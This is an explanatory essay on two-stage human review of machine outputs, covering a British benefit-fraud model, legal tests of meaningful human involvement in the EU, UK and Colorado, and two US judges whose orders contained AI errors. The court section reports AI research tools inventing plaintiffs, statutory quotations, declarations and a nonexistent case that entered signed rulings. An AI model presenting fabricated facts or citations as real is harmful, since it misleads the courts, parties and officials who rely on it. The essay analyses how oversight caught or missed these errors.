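# Two-stage human review of algorithmic outputs: who checks what, when, and at what cost in time

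## What is two-stage human review, and what problem does it address?

Two-stage human review is a way for people to check a machine's work. Every case passes through a quick or automatic first stage, and only some go on to a second, in which a person examines the file thoroughly. Benefit agencies, tax authorities, courts and social media companies run versions of it, though few use the name. The more familiar terms "human in the loop" and "human oversight" cover almost any arrangement that gives a person some part in the decision.

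Institutions split review into two stages because they are short of reviewer time. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time each output takes at the depth the institution requires, and C is the reviewer time available. Naito offers this as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, though the arithmetic is hard to dispute.

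In an invented office, a model produces 10,000 outputs a week and a proper check takes 15 minutes, so checking them all would take 2,500 hours. Forty reviewers with 30 hours a week each supply 1,200 hours, which is the office's *review capacity*. *Utilisation*, the share of capacity that arriving work uses up, would be 208%. The office can check 4,800 cases properly and leave 5,200 unchecked, give all 10,000 about seven minutes each, or hire 44 more people. Hiring works until the volume grows again. Naito objects that it adds capacity linearly at best, while the load can compound.

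Two-stage review deliberately leaves some cases unreviewed. Suppose an automatic first stage selects 2,000 of the 10,000 cases for human review. Reviewers then have up to 36 minutes for each, which is more than they need. But no reviewer sees the other 8,000, and if 1% of those are wrong, 80 wrong outputs take effect every week.

Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, objected that an institution with enough staff to review every decision faithfully would not need the automation. This seems a sound objection to any promise of full review. An institution that splits the work has already given up on full review, so how it picks the cases matters a great deal. In Clyde's example, content moderation, the machine decides which posts look suspect and which of those to remove at once rather than pass to a moderator.

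### The terms, in one benefit office

New claimants of Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, can ask for an advance to cover their bills until the first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gave 1.4 million of these advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official description published in December 2025, a machine-learning model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, and an employee reviews high-risk requests before any money goes out.

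An *output* is whatever the machine produces in one case: here a risk score, elsewhere a ranking, a draft or a finished decision. The *first stage* is the step that every case passes and that settles which cases get a thorough look, in this office the model's scoring. The *second stage* is the thorough human review, in this office the employee's reading of a referred request. *Routing* is the rule that connects them, for example "refer every request that scores above 80", and the 80 is the *threshold*. (The numbers are made up; DWP does not publish its own.)

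An office can also set two thresholds. Murić and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, describe a policy that accepts confident cases at one end of the scale, rejects them at the other and sends the ambiguous middle to people. A benefit office might pay every request scoring below 20, refuse every request above 90 and have employees read the rest. This saves hours, but an honest claimant with a score of 95 is refused without anyone reading the request. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, a study of assurance rules for public services, argues that organisations should have to justify choices like this, which are easy to mistake for technical settings. The study finds that British and EU reporting expectations do not consistently cover how cases are routed to review.

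An *override* is a reviewer's decision to depart from the output, as when an employee approves a request that the model rated high-risk. Sometimes reviewers have the formal authority to override but little freedom to use it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes such a case in Polish job centres, which used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it. Whether such review satisfies legal requirements, such as the oversight rule in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, depends on what the reviewer could actually do.

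A *missed error* is a wrong output that takes effect because no reviewer saw it or the reviewer accepted it. For example, a fraudster's request scores 10, and the office pays. Reviewers who see a wrong output may still accept it because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. For instance, an employee has a payslip that confirms the claimant's story but declines the advance because the screen shows "high risk".

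*Rubber-stamping* is approval without an examination that could have changed the result. A well-known case is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which between 2016 and 2019 matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices from the discrepancies. According to the EDPS, many employees processed the notices without proper review, under targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. Rubber-stamping differs from automation bias, in which a reviewer looks at the evidence but defers to the machine, and the two have different remedies. More time will not necessarily correct automation bias, but it may help reviewers who rubber-stamp because they have no time to look.

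### One claim, four arrangements

Suppose an honest woman asks for an advance, and the model gives her a high fraud score because her circumstances resemble those in past frauds. A fraudster in the same batch submits a request that looks ordinary. What happens to each of them depends on where in the process the office assigns human reviewers.

The machine can sort the requests and leave only the flagged ones to a person, as DWP's does. An employee reviews all the available information on the woman's request before payment, then approves or declines it. A person therefore always checks her wrong flag, but nobody checks the fraudster's low score, so he gets his money unless another fraud control stops him. Humans evidently decide only the referred requests, because although DWP states that humans make all payment decisions, the same document compares flagged requests with ones that are "approved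 automatically". DWP withholds the scale of the model's use, so outsiders cannot tell what share of requests a person decides.

The department used to make all claimants attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the same system, rejects a return to checking everyone because it would be inefficient and add steps for every legitimate claimant. Instead, employees also receive a random selection of requests as a control group. This works as a *sample audit*, a thorough review of randomly chosen cases to estimate the error rate among all of them. By DWP's own figures, the model is around three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. The department can use the sample to estimate roughly how much fraud there is among requests in general, but low-scoring requests outside the sample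 still go unread.

In a "human-on-appeal" system, the model decides each case, and a person reviews a refusal only if the applicant objects. Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) describe this design in *How AI can learn from the law* and contrast it with the usual one, in which a person validates each output. They favor it partly because they expect it to cost less, with appeals in only some cases, and partly because the person affected may know something that the model's inputs left out. But applicants must know they can appeal and have the energy to do it, and wrong refusals that they don't appeal are never reviewed. Fraudulent requests that the model approves also go unreviewed, because the fraudster has no reason to appeal.

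Cohen and colleagues would let anyone affected by a decision appeal it, including a relative or an insurer. That helps when a wrong approval harms an identifiable person, but a benefit office's mistaken payments rarely do. The appealed cases are therefore skewed toward denials. ACUS, which advises US federal agencies on procedure, published recommendations on checking decision quality in 2021. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* warns agencies against judging quality by appeal decisions alone, because appealed cases may not be representative.

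Another option is to have two people review the file. For example, one employee declines the woman's request, and a colleague confirms or challenges the refusal before the notice goes out. The EDPS calls this the four-eyes principle and distinguishes two versions. In the sequential version, the colleague reviews a decision already made. In the parallel version, both judge at the same time without knowing each other's view. The parallel version prevents the colleague from deferring to the first employee but requires two full reviews. Neither version helps catch the fraudster if the model approved him, because the colleague only sees what the first employee saw.

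The institution may further limit which cases get a second review by choosing which decisions to double-check. One example comes from a system where a person, rather than a machine, makes the first decision. US law requires the Social Security Administration to re-examine at least half of the disability awards that state agencies approve, before they take effect. The rule covers only favourable decisions, so an applicant whom the state agency wrongly refused doesn't get this review and has to appeal.

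The office can also keep the same number of reviewers but change the order of the steps. An employee opens the woman's file with the score hidden, records "approve", and only then learns that the model rated the request high-risk. She can keep her answer or change it, and the file shows both. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* compares this order with the more common one, in which the reviewer sees the output first. The EDPS suggests it for tasks that are not time-sensitive, as a way to detect automation bias. If the office did this for every request, a person would have a chance to catch any error, but the work would again take more hours than the office has. If it did this only for flagged requests, the fraudster's unflagged request would still get through.

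Hiding the score is also difficult, because an employee who knows that she receives only suspicious requests can infer the model's output. DWP therefore mixes control cases in with the high-risk ones, leaves the risk rating out of the referral, and does not tell employees that the model generated the referral. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, the campaign group's account of what it learned over three years, also reports hidden scores and a randomised mix of cases.

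### Before or after the decision takes effect

The EDPS treats the time before an output takes effect as the most important for oversight, because a person can still prevent the harm. Sample audits usually come afterwards. They can show that a system goes wrong for some group, but by then the sampled decisions have done their damage, and people outside the sample may never hear of the problem. ACUS adds an intermediate option, in which an agency reviews a decision after issuing it but before the time for an appeal runs out, and so can catch some errors before they take hold.

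Review before a decision takes effect is most valuable when correcting the decision later would undo little of the harm. DWP can try to recover an advance it wrongly paid, although the claimant then has a debt. But if it wrongly refuses an advance, paying the money three weeks later may not make up for a lost tenancy.

Review also makes people wait, including those who have done nothing wrong. DWP puts the median extra delay at one day for requests that the model flagged and an employee then approved. That is short, but the median doesn't show how long the worst-affected claimants waited.

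It is also not always obvious when a decision takes effect. The EDPS mentions systems that pick out people for arrest and search. A human assessment may lead to a suspect's release, but by then the police have already arrested him. Putting a payment on hold also affects someone before a human reviews the case, though much less severely.

### Three tests

To compare arrangements one needs to know how many errors each corrects, how long people wait, and how many reviewer hours it takes.

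A count of the corrections from second-stage review should subtract the errors that reviewers add. According to the Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*, reviewers completed about 358,000 reviews in fiscal year 2024 and sent about 14,700 cases back to the states, which led to about 5,700 reversals, or one for roughly every 62 reviews. But the agency expects only about 3,200 of those reversals to stand after all appeals. Some of the other 2,500 will presumably be overturned because the applicant presents new evidence. In others, the state's decision may have been correct and the second stage may have introduced the error.

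The reviews and resulting appeals cost $74 million, or a little over $200 per review, which gives some idea of the labour involved. The agency's report has no figure for how much longer applicants waited.

The tests conflict with one another. If the invented office lowers its threshold and refers 4,000 requests instead of 2,000, a person will see some of the 80 errors that previously went unreviewed. The reviews then take 1,000 hours a week rather than 500, and another 2,000 people wait for an answer. At 5,000 referrals, the reviewers run out of hours and a queue starts to build.

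Average waiting times can also hide which groups wait more often. In 2024/25, DWP's model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, but the employees who reviewed the referred requests were no more likely to reject those from non-UK nationals. A larger share of non-UK nationals therefore had to wait for a check that cleared them. The department said it would retrain the model.

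## What must a reviewer be able to do for the review to count in law?

A person's part in a decision can change which legal duties apply to it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits, with exceptions, decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal consequences for someone or otherwise affect them significantly. The prohibition does not apply if a person plays a meaningful part in the decision, which gives organisations an incentive to name an employee as reviewer even if that employee has little influence on the outcome.

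The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, tried to close this loophole in its guidelines. Under these guidelines, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". But nobody had fully defined what makes involvement meaningful, and in March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), tried to do so in a consultation draft. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) draws on the guidelines, academic literature, some court decisions and the experience of the AP's staff. It is meant for people who design or carry out reviews, and the AP stresses that it is not a checklist.

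Article 22 also provides for human intervention after a decision. Under some of its exceptions, an organisation may decide by machine alone but must protect the affected person's rights with safeguards that include human intervention. The AP wrote mainly about review before the decision, though it considers the same components relevant to both.

In a two-stage review, the legal status of a decision therefore depends on where the routing rule sends the case. Suppose the benefit office with two thresholds were in an EU country. On a plain reading of Article 22, its automatic refusal of the honest claimant who scored 95 would be a solely automated decision, even if employees carefully read the requests that score between the thresholds. The office would need an exception to cover that refusal.

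### Deciding and signing

The harder cases are those in which a person makes the final decision but relies heavily on the algorithm. The EDPS considers it a mistake to assume that human supervision means no automated decision takes place. Its example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation".

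Frequent agreement is weak evidence on its own, however. If a tool is right in 95 cases out of 100, a careful officer who checks every file will agree with it about 95 times, while an officer who checks nothing will agree 100 times. Over a few dozen cases, the two would be hard to tell apart. They differ in whether they examined anything that could have led to a different answer, and an agreement rate doesn't show that.

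To deal with the uncertainty, the EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when operators rely heavily on its recommendations, and to arrange effective oversight accordingly. This is design advice, since the EDPS expressly offers no legal interpretation.

In *meaningful human involvement*, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says the critical question is whether a person can exercise real influence over the decision before it applies, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who applies the automated result without considering whether it was appropriate does not provide meaningful involvement.

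Most of the employers that the ICO asked about their automated recruitment tools thought the tools only supported decisions, mainly because they believed their staff were meaningfully involved. The evidence the ICO saw of their actual practice did not support this belief. A manager who knows that a recruiter clicks "reject" may sincerely think that the recruiter is making the decision.

### Authority, evidence and competence

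All of these tests require the reviewer to have authority to change the result. So does the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a 2026 law on automated tools in hiring, lending and other important decisions. The law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines "meaningful human review" as review by someone whom the company designates and who can approve, modify or override the decision. California's privacy regulations have a comparable requirement with a compliance date of the same day. According to the law firm Taft's summary in *Reminder* (2026), the reviewer must have the authority to make or change the decision based on their own analysis.

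Reviewers with the formal authority to override a system may still be reluctant to use it. The EDPS points out that operators may hesitate because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. The AP gives the example of an intermediary that handles claims for insurers who would rather pay fewer of them. The intermediary instructs both the people who design the algorithm and the people who check it not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. An assessor there can reverse a refusal, but doing so too often will draw complaints.

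Experts may also have knowledge but no authority. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Even a reviewer with full authority needs information beyond the output. The AP says assessors must consider all data relevant to the decision, which can include more than the algorithm processed. If they are not free to judge what else matters, the decision may still count as solely automated. In the AP's example, a warehouse's algorithm flags an employee as an underperformer because he clocked in later than his colleagues. An assessor who can open the calendar sees that he had a dentist's appointment, while one who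 has only the attendance data can confirm only that he was late.

Colorado's definition similarly requires the reviewer to consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and not to default to the system's output. A company that gives its reviewers little evidence might argue that they considered everything "available". The AP's questions for designers go further, since they cover whether assessors can get information that the algorithm lacks. The AP accepts that this sometimes means contacting the person concerned. It also recognises that a request for more information can burden that person, and data protection law limits how much an organisation may collect.

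Competence depends partly on training and partly on knowing what the output means. In the AP's example, an assessor interviews a job applicant and concludes that he lacks leadership qualities, but an algorithm has given him a 9 for leadership based on the writing style of his cover letter. She starts to doubt herself because her impression is harder to justify than the algorithm's number. Knowing what the score was based on would presumably help her.

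Colorado's legislators require that the reviewer have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of input data and the principal factors behind the output. Developers don't have to reveal source code or model weights, but they must give the companies that use their tools instructions for meaningful human review, where applicable. How well this works will depend on the system. The AP expects that organisations can generally arrange good review of algorithms that follow a simple decision tree. Machine learning is more difficult because the computer determines the exact link between input and output, and a list of principal factors may not explain a particular score.

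A reviewer with authority, evidence and training will not necessarily decide better than the machine. The AP repeatedly notes that people have biases too, and that they may struggle to weigh many factors at once. To meet the legal tests, a person must really take part in the decision but need not improve it.

### Colorado makes the employer prove it

Involving a person in a decision is less likely to exempt a company from Colorado's law than from the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Colorado's law applies when an output "materially influences" a consequential decision, even if a person makes that decision. To meet this standard, the output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring the candidates.

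An outsider would find the second condition hard to establish, because the effect takes place in a hiring manager's head. Colorado's Department of Law dealt with this in the rules it adopted on 19 November 2026. Staney, who writes a newsletter on recruiting, quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026). Under Rule 6.2, the state presumes material influence if the tool produced a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. An employer who argues that the output made no difference has to produce evidence.

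Rule 6.3, as Staney quotes it, lists evidence that can show a review counts. The evidence can be that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, and that they had the authority, the subject expertise and "the time reasonably necessary" to do so. It can also be that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score, but she can probably rebut it if she has evidence of her review. She cannot rebut it if she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

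This goes some way toward the presumption that the EDPS recommended, although Colorado presumes only that the output influenced the decision, not that the machine made it. Putting the burden on the employer also seems fair, since the employer can keep notes on how its managers decide and a rejected applicant cannot.

The item about inconsistent decisions is more problematic, because a firm could collect a few overrides for the file, while a careful manager with an accurate tool may have none to show. According to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026), participants at a public hearing on the draft rules in October disagreed over how to treat an independent human review that reaches the same result as the machine. They also asked whether review on request is meaningful because of its independence and quality or because it changes the outcome. Independence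 and quality seem the better test, because if only a changed outcome counted, reviewers could satisfy the law by reversing correct decisions.

Ranked lists pose a particular problem for two-stage review. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes a common case in *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026). An employer receives several hundred applications, a tool ranks them, and the manager mainly interviews the people at the top. Suppose there are 300 applications and each takes ten minutes to read properly. Reading them all would take 50 hours, while reading the top 20 would take a little over three. Even if the manager examines those 20 carefully, that doesn't help the employer when one of the other 280 applicants complains, because nobody read that person's application and the ranking was the only reason. It is difficult to see how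 the employer could rebut the presumption for that applicant.

Colorado's law excludes fraud prevention, content moderation, and tools used solely to summarise, organise or route information for human review. It covers public benefits, but the Department of Law wrote in October that the act does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). A Colorado agency that ran something like DWP's fraud model would apparently be exempt both because it is a government body and because the model is meant to prevent fraud.

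Enforcement may also be slow. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to cure a violation. The AI company xAI has challenged the act in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to seek an injunction, and the attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. The rules become final 20 days after publication.

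### Review on request, within commercial reason

Colorado also gives people a right to human review after the decision. This right applies to an "adverse outcome", which includes a refusal, a termination, a material cut in a benefit or service, and markedly worse prices or terms. The company must describe within 30 days, in plain language, what it decided and what part the tool played. The affected person can then request corrections to inaccurate personal data and "meaningful human review and reconsideration".

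The right to correction does not extend to opinions, predictions or scores. A rejected applicant can use it to correct a wrong employment date, but she needs the human reviewer if she wants a better score because she thinks hers is unfair.

According to Staney, the company must confirm a request for review within 10 days and complete the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in it. A company therefore can't use a second model to draft the reviewer's reasons, so people have to do all the work.

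Suppose a large employer rejects 9,000 applicants in one hiring round and 5% of them ask for review. At half an hour each, the 450 reviews take 225 hours. Spread over 45 days, that is about 35 hours a week, or one full-time reviewer. If 20% ask, the employer needs four. These workloads are manageable, but the employer does not control how many applicants ask, and a newspaper story about the tool could multiply the requests within days.

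The legislature required companies to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the adopted rules list factors for judging this, including the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of review, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified personnel.

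That last factor is troubling. If Clyde is right that institutions automate because they lack reviewers, the same shortage could excuse them from examining the cases of people who appeal. The rules offer some protection, since a company that declines a review must support its refusal with specific evidence. It is not yet clear whether the attorney general will accept a shortage caused by the company's own hiring decisions. A stricter approach would count only shortages the company could not reasonably have avoided.

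California gives businesses an incentive to provide human review. Its regulations generally let people opt out of automated technology in significant decisions, but Taft lists a human appeal process among the limited exceptions. A business therefore has a reason to pay for reviewers if it wants to avoid running a separate process for everyone who opts out.

### What the person is for, and how long they get

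The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price warned in 2023 that combining people and machines can easily produce the worst of both. In the passage that the EDPS quotes, they describe how human slowness delays the algorithm and human bias undermines its consistency, while the algorithm's speed and rigidity make it harder for people to judge a case in context. Lawmakers run this risk when they require human involvement without deciding what the person should contribute.

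The employee who reads the honest woman's flagged request for an advance might be there to catch factual mistakes, such as a misread payslip, to allow for circumstances that no model could anticipate, or to protect claimants from a model that treats some nationalities worse than others. Checking a payslip takes minutes, and understanding unusual circumstances may take a phone call. Unequal treatment of a group usually won't show up in a single file, however long the employee looks, so the office would have to compare results across many cases to find it.

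The AP gives the fullest account of the purpose of human review. In its view, algorithms reflect general patterns, while the assessor looks at the individual case to protect against machine errors and what the AP calls digital rigidity. For example, a misplaced comma can make an ordinary amount look like fraud, but a person would recognise the typing mistake. Article 14 of the EU AI Act has a broader aim, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which gives little guidance to an employee reviewing a particular file.

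Colorado's legislators instead defined the reviewer's powers, training and information in some detail, but did not identify the kinds of error the reviewer should look for. The criticism therefore applies somewhat to Colorado's statute and much less to the AP's draft, which isn't law.

A more serious gap is that Colorado's statutory definition of meaningful human review sets no requirement for the reviewer's time or caseload. The ICO's critical question and California's three-part test of human involvement set none either, although one could argue that a reviewer without time has no real influence. The EDPS does treat time as a condition. It says that when a system encounters circumstances its designers did not expect, human oversight helps only if the operator has "sufficient time to react" and an interface that supports intervention. The AP includes workload among the components of meaningful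 intervention.

Of the Colorado and California provisions, only Colorado's new rules mention time explicitly, with "the time reasonably necessary" as part of the evidence against the presumption. The phrase contains no number, and a reasonable time for reviewing a mortgage refusal will differ from one for a warehouse job. Still, it could be easier to test than the other items, because dividing the time a manager had by the number of cases she reviewed gives an upper limit on her average review time, while whether she exercised independent judgment has to be inferred.

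The invented office from earlier had forty reviewers supplying 1,200 hours a week. If they sign off on all 10,000 outputs, they can have spent at most 7.2 minutes per case on average, although a proper check takes 15. Even if a company in that position could show training certificates, a written power to override and full access to the files, its staffing records would still count against it. Recruiting teams are likely to have such records, since Staney recalls from 20 years in the industry that teams always tracked how fast recruiters worked but never how they made decisions.

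## How do courts check machine-drafted rulings and machine-sorted evidence?

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges issued rulings containing errors that came from generative AI. In both cases, lawyers in the lawsuit pointed out the errors, rather than anyone in the judge's office. The errors got through even though few reviewers have as much authority as a federal judge, who also has legal training and the whole case file. A judge can clearly change the outcome, which is one thing a regulator might ask about a reviewer.

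### Two drafts that skipped review

On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit involving CorMedix. Three weeks later, defence lawyers wrote to him about mistakes in it. In an October letter to the Administrative Office of the US Courts, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research. The intern had told nobody and had broken the policies of both the law school and the judge's office. An early draft then went onto the docket, the official record of the case, without the usual several levels of review.

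On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order against parts of House Bill 1193, a state law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and universities. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed four phrases to the law that do not appear in it, and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. The supposed plaintiffs included the Mississippi Library Association, according to Arrington (2026) in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*.

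Wingate (2025) also wrote to the Administrative Office, explaining that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile public information from the docket as a basis for drafting. Here too, an early draft had gone onto the docket without the usual review, which includes a cite-checking tool. He called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight".

The two judges wrote a day apart, and both described the ruling as "a draft that should have never been docketed". Their accounts come from the people responsible, though they may well be accurate. Robinson notes that the appeal court, too, relied on Wingate's own explanation of how the errors arose.

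### The corrected order was wrong too

The state's lawyers flagged the errors in the Mississippi order within two days, and Wingate replaced it on 23 July. But the corrected version still cited a nonexistent case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, as a decision of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit. The news site Mississippi Today questioned the citation that month.

In August, Wingate issued a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order that blocked the same parts of the law. It incorporated the corrected order by reference, according to a passage of the appeals court's opinion reproduced in a partisan blog post, Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026). The nonexistent case therefore became part of the basis for a second ruling.

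Wingate's explanation does not cover this. The corrected order is unlikely to be another misfiled draft, since he issued it specifically to fix errors. In his October letter, Wingate dealt with the errors the state had identified in its motion but did not mention *Cousins*, although the newspaper had reported the problem almost three months earlier. He also did not say whether the corrected order went through the usual review.

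Whoever corrected the order probably worked from the state's list of complaints. That works if the rest of the document is sound, but there is no reason to trust the rest of an order that contains invented witnesses. Somebody should have checked every name, quotation and citation again.

Wingate treated the errors as clerical. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports that he relied on a procedural rule that lets courts correct clerical mistakes and oversights. He also refused the state's request to put the original order back on the docket, explaining in his letter that people without lawyers might cite the flawed order in future cases.

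That is a legitimate concern, but he could have met it by marking the order as superseded, as the state had asked. A reviewer needs the original to find out what went wrong. The appeal judges called themselves "lucky" that the state had attached a copy to a later motion. Neals also withdrew his draft from public view, but he at least acknowledged in a footnote to his final opinion that the court had issued a preliminary draft by mistake.

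### The appeal court sends the case to another judge

On 22 October 2026 a panel of the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Mississippi, vacated the injunction in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* and ordered the district's chief judge to reassign the case. The panel did not decide whether House Bill 1193 is constitutional. It imposed no sanction on Wingate, whereas lawyers who file invented citations can face fines and referral to the bar.

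Appeal courts rarely reassign a case. The panel first asked whether Wingate would have substantial difficulty setting aside his earlier views. National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) quotes the panel's answer. Wingate had cut the invented facts from his order without explaining why the order should stand without them, and the panel thought he might be tempted to prove that his first view had been right. It also considered public respect for the judiciary and the burden of starting again with a new judge.

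Any reviewer who finds that some of the evidence behind a decision is false has to ask whether the remaining evidence still supports the decision. Correcting the document without doing this leaves the decision itself unreviewed.

It is unclear how much the AI errors contributed to the reversal. The panel also held that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents, so it might have reversed the injunction anyway. The harshest language, including an accusation that the district court had ignored the law "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda", comes from only two of the three judges. Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph, which contains the remedy.

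Much of the burden falls on the teachers, students and parents who sued, though they had no part in the drafting. They have lost the injunction and must argue their case again. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026), an Associated Press report, their lawyer expects the blocked parts of the law to take effect seven days after the deadline to request a rehearing passes or the court denies a request.

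### A missing gate and a missing reader

Every draft ruling in Wingate's chambers was supposed to go through a second stage of review. By his account, the July order failed because nothing prevented an unreviewed draft from reaching the docket. More careful review would not have helped, because the reviewers never received the draft. The chambers lacked a step that would hold back a ruling until somebody confirmed it had been reviewed.

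Wingate may also have signed the order without reading it. Arrington reports that he signed it, but Wingate did not say whether he had read it first. A judge who knew the case would presumably have noticed 11 unfamiliar plaintiffs.

Wingate now requires a second law clerk to independently review every draft opinion, order and memorandum decision before he receives it. Staff must also print all cited cases from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach them to the final draft. The table compares these measures with the errors in his orders.

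| Error | Where a checker would see it | Measure most likely to catch it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plaintiffs who were not in the case | The complaint | Second clerk |
| Phrases that are not in the law | The text of the law | Second clerk |
| Declarations that are not in the record | The case file | Second clerk |
| A case that does not exist | Westlaw | Printed cases |
| Misread precedents | The precedents, read closely | Second clerk or the judge |

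The printing rule is the cleverer of the two because a clerk can skim a plausible citation and accept it, but nobody can print a nonexistent case like *Cousins* from Westlaw. Missing printouts also show anyone about to docket a draft that it is unfinished, provided that person checks for them. A filing system that refused a ruling until the second clerk had signed it off would be stricter. Neither judge described such a system, and neither explained exactly how his draft got onto the docket.

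Neals responded differently, by putting in writing a ban on generative AI for legal research and drafting that he had previously given his staff only orally. A written ban removes one excuse, but it would not necessarily have stopped the intern, who was also violating the law school's strict policy, and it doesn't help anyone detect a violation. Neals relies on what he calls an enhanced multi-level review for that, though he gave no details of what has changed.

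A complete ban on AI would be hard to define because ordinary research tools now have AI built in. Neals distinguishes using these tools from generating content with AI. Both judges also disclosed that their cite-checking tool uses AI and that clerks verify its work. Without that verification, one AI tool would be checking another's output.

These measures take time. If a judge's chambers issues 300 orders a year and a second clerk needs three hours to check each one, the checks take 900 hours, or roughly half of a clerk's working year. Looking up citations is much faster. At two minutes per citation, a clerk could check all 40 in an order in 80 minutes. Checking only ten at random would save an hour, but the clerk would have a 75% chance of missing a single invented case among the 40.

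Chambers with too few clerks could therefore look up every citation in every order but reserve the second clerk's close reading for orders that decide something important. An order giving a party another week to reply hardly needs one. Wingate's rule treats all orders alike, which is safer as long as his clerks can keep up. If they can't, they may start to skim even the important orders.

### How common AI is in judges' chambers

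For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 answered. Of these, 22.4% used at least one AI tool in their work weekly or daily, others did so monthly or rarely, and 38.4% had never used any of the tools listed. The judges preferred tools made for legal work to general ones such as ChatGPT.

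Legal research was the most common use, and it was also the most common among other people in chambers. This is relevant to the Neals episode because an invented case can enter a draft during research.

Chambers' rules on AI vary widely. About a third of the judges permit or encourage their staff to use it, 20.4% formally prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it without a ban, and 24.1% have no official policy. Nearly half said that court administration had not provided any AI training.

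With 112 answers, chance alone could move the 38.4% by about nine percentage points in either direction. The 390 judges who didn't reply are a bigger problem, because they may have been too busy, uninterested in AI or unwilling to discuss it, and the survey doesn't show which. Only six appeal judges answered, too few to represent their group. The figures for staff could well be too low, because judges can't report use they don't know about. Neals's intern, for example, hid the use of ChatGPT.

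Judges have had little central guidance. The Administrative Office issued interim advice on 31 July 2025, about a week after Wingate replaced his order. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the advice allows "use of and experimentation with AI tools" and recommends that users consider whether to disclose that use.

### Deciding before drafting

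Wingate's clerk used AI early, to summarise the docket for a first draft. A judge who receives such a draft learns about the case partly from an AI summary. She could instead first read the file, decide the case and write a short note with the result, the facts she relied on and her main reasons. An AI tool would then turn the note into a full draft. The benefit office's employee does much the same when she records her answer before she sees the fraud score.

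The judge can then check the draft against something she wrote herself. If the draft reaches a different result or relies on a witness she has never heard of, she should notice. A note listing the parties would have exposed the 11 extra plaintiffs in Mississippi. Someone would still have had to look up the citations to expose *Cousins*, because a tool can add an invented case while writing up a sound decision.

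A dated note would also show who did the reasoning. With one, a judge who decided before drafting could show that AI had not replaced legal judgment. The Fifth Circuit could not tell from Wingate's orders who had done the reasoning, and wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored the governing law. In another case in February 2026, the court had already discussed a district judge who told a newspaper that he used AI as an adjunct to his work, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). The panel in that case quoted a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment".

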